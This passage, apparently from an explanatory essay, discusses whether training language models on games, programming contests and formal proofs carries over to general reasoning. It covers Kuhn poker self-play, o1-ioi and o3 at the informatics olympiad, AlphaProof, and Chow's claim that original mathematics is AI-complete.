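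Liu and colleagues trained a language model with four billion parameters that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It played against continually updated copies of itself, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only for the result. After training on Kuhn poker alone, it did 8.6% better on a set of mathematics tests and 8.4% better on general reasoning, although it had seen no mathematics problems in this training. Imitating 25,000 games by an expert player helped less. The researchers found that the model used similar methods in its play and in mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

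That would be a striking example of transfer between seemingly unrelated tasks. But the games may mainly have taught the model to use abilities it already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen. When they rewarded an earlier model from the same family, Qwen, at random for its answers to mathematics problems, its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do.

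When Liu and colleagues applied their method to a more advanced model that had already learned to reason at length, the average gain was only 2%. This also suggests that most of the benefit of training on games is a general habit of working step by step. If so, the benefit will be largest in models that lack the habit, and learning more games will not keep adding to it. Games may still be a good way to teach a model to reason carefully.

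### Where general models overtook specialised ones

Programming contests went differently from chess. In 2024, OpenAI prepared a system called o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. It was based on o1, a general reasoning model, with further training in programming. People also designed its contest strategy. The system generated thousands of solutions to each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked them and submitted the most promising. Under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the students, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field.

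Its successor o3 did much better on the same problems without any of this machinery. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3 scored about 396 points, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. It learned some of the tactics on its own during training. For a difficult problem, it sometimes wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one, and compared their answers to catch errors. On the contest website Codeforces, o3 earned a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi using its full strategy.

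This comparison shows that hand-designed tactics became unnecessary, but it doesn't show that breadth was the reason. Both systems came from general models, and o3 had much more training by trial and error, including on programming problems. A specialized system with the same amount of training might have done as well or better.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method of learning to mathematics by combining it with a language model. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so a correct proof played the same role as a won game. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

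A year later, two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Google's had some special preparation, including a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems, so it was not purely a generalist.

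Contest problems have known solutions, but by 2026 general models were also doing original research. Claude's attack on HAWK, the later results on lattices, and the algorithm an OpenAI model used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis all required new mathematics. The same kinds of model still lose at chess to a program limited to searching a few thousand positions.

The reason is probably that chess, like Go, gives a specialist program exact rules, a clear result and trials that take little computation. A mathematician has far more possible next steps and no reliable score for a half-finished proof, and the next problem may require ideas from another field. People have also written down a vast amount of mathematics and programming with the reasoning included, which a language model can learn from, whereas records of chess games mostly contain only the moves.

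Timothy Chow suggested that original mathematics is AI-complete while board games are not. His claim about games has held up well. The methods that made Stockfish a champion did not produce a mathematician, whereas the methods that produced systems capable of original mathematics also produced systems for programming, translation and many other tasks, as he would expect. But AlphaProof complicates this contrast, because it reached silver-medal level with a training method developed for Go. It also needed a language model, partly to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean for practice. Today's general models also learn to reason partly by trial and error with automatic rewards, much as game programs do. Much of what worked in games therefore proved useful in mathematics once researchers added broad knowledge learned from text.

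If mathematics is AI-complete in Chow's sense, the methods behind a machine mathematician should also produce a good chess player. Queen partly meets that condition, but it uses a chess network that others had trained. The evolved search programs rely on much less existing work, but they lose even when the expert programs are on their weakest settings.
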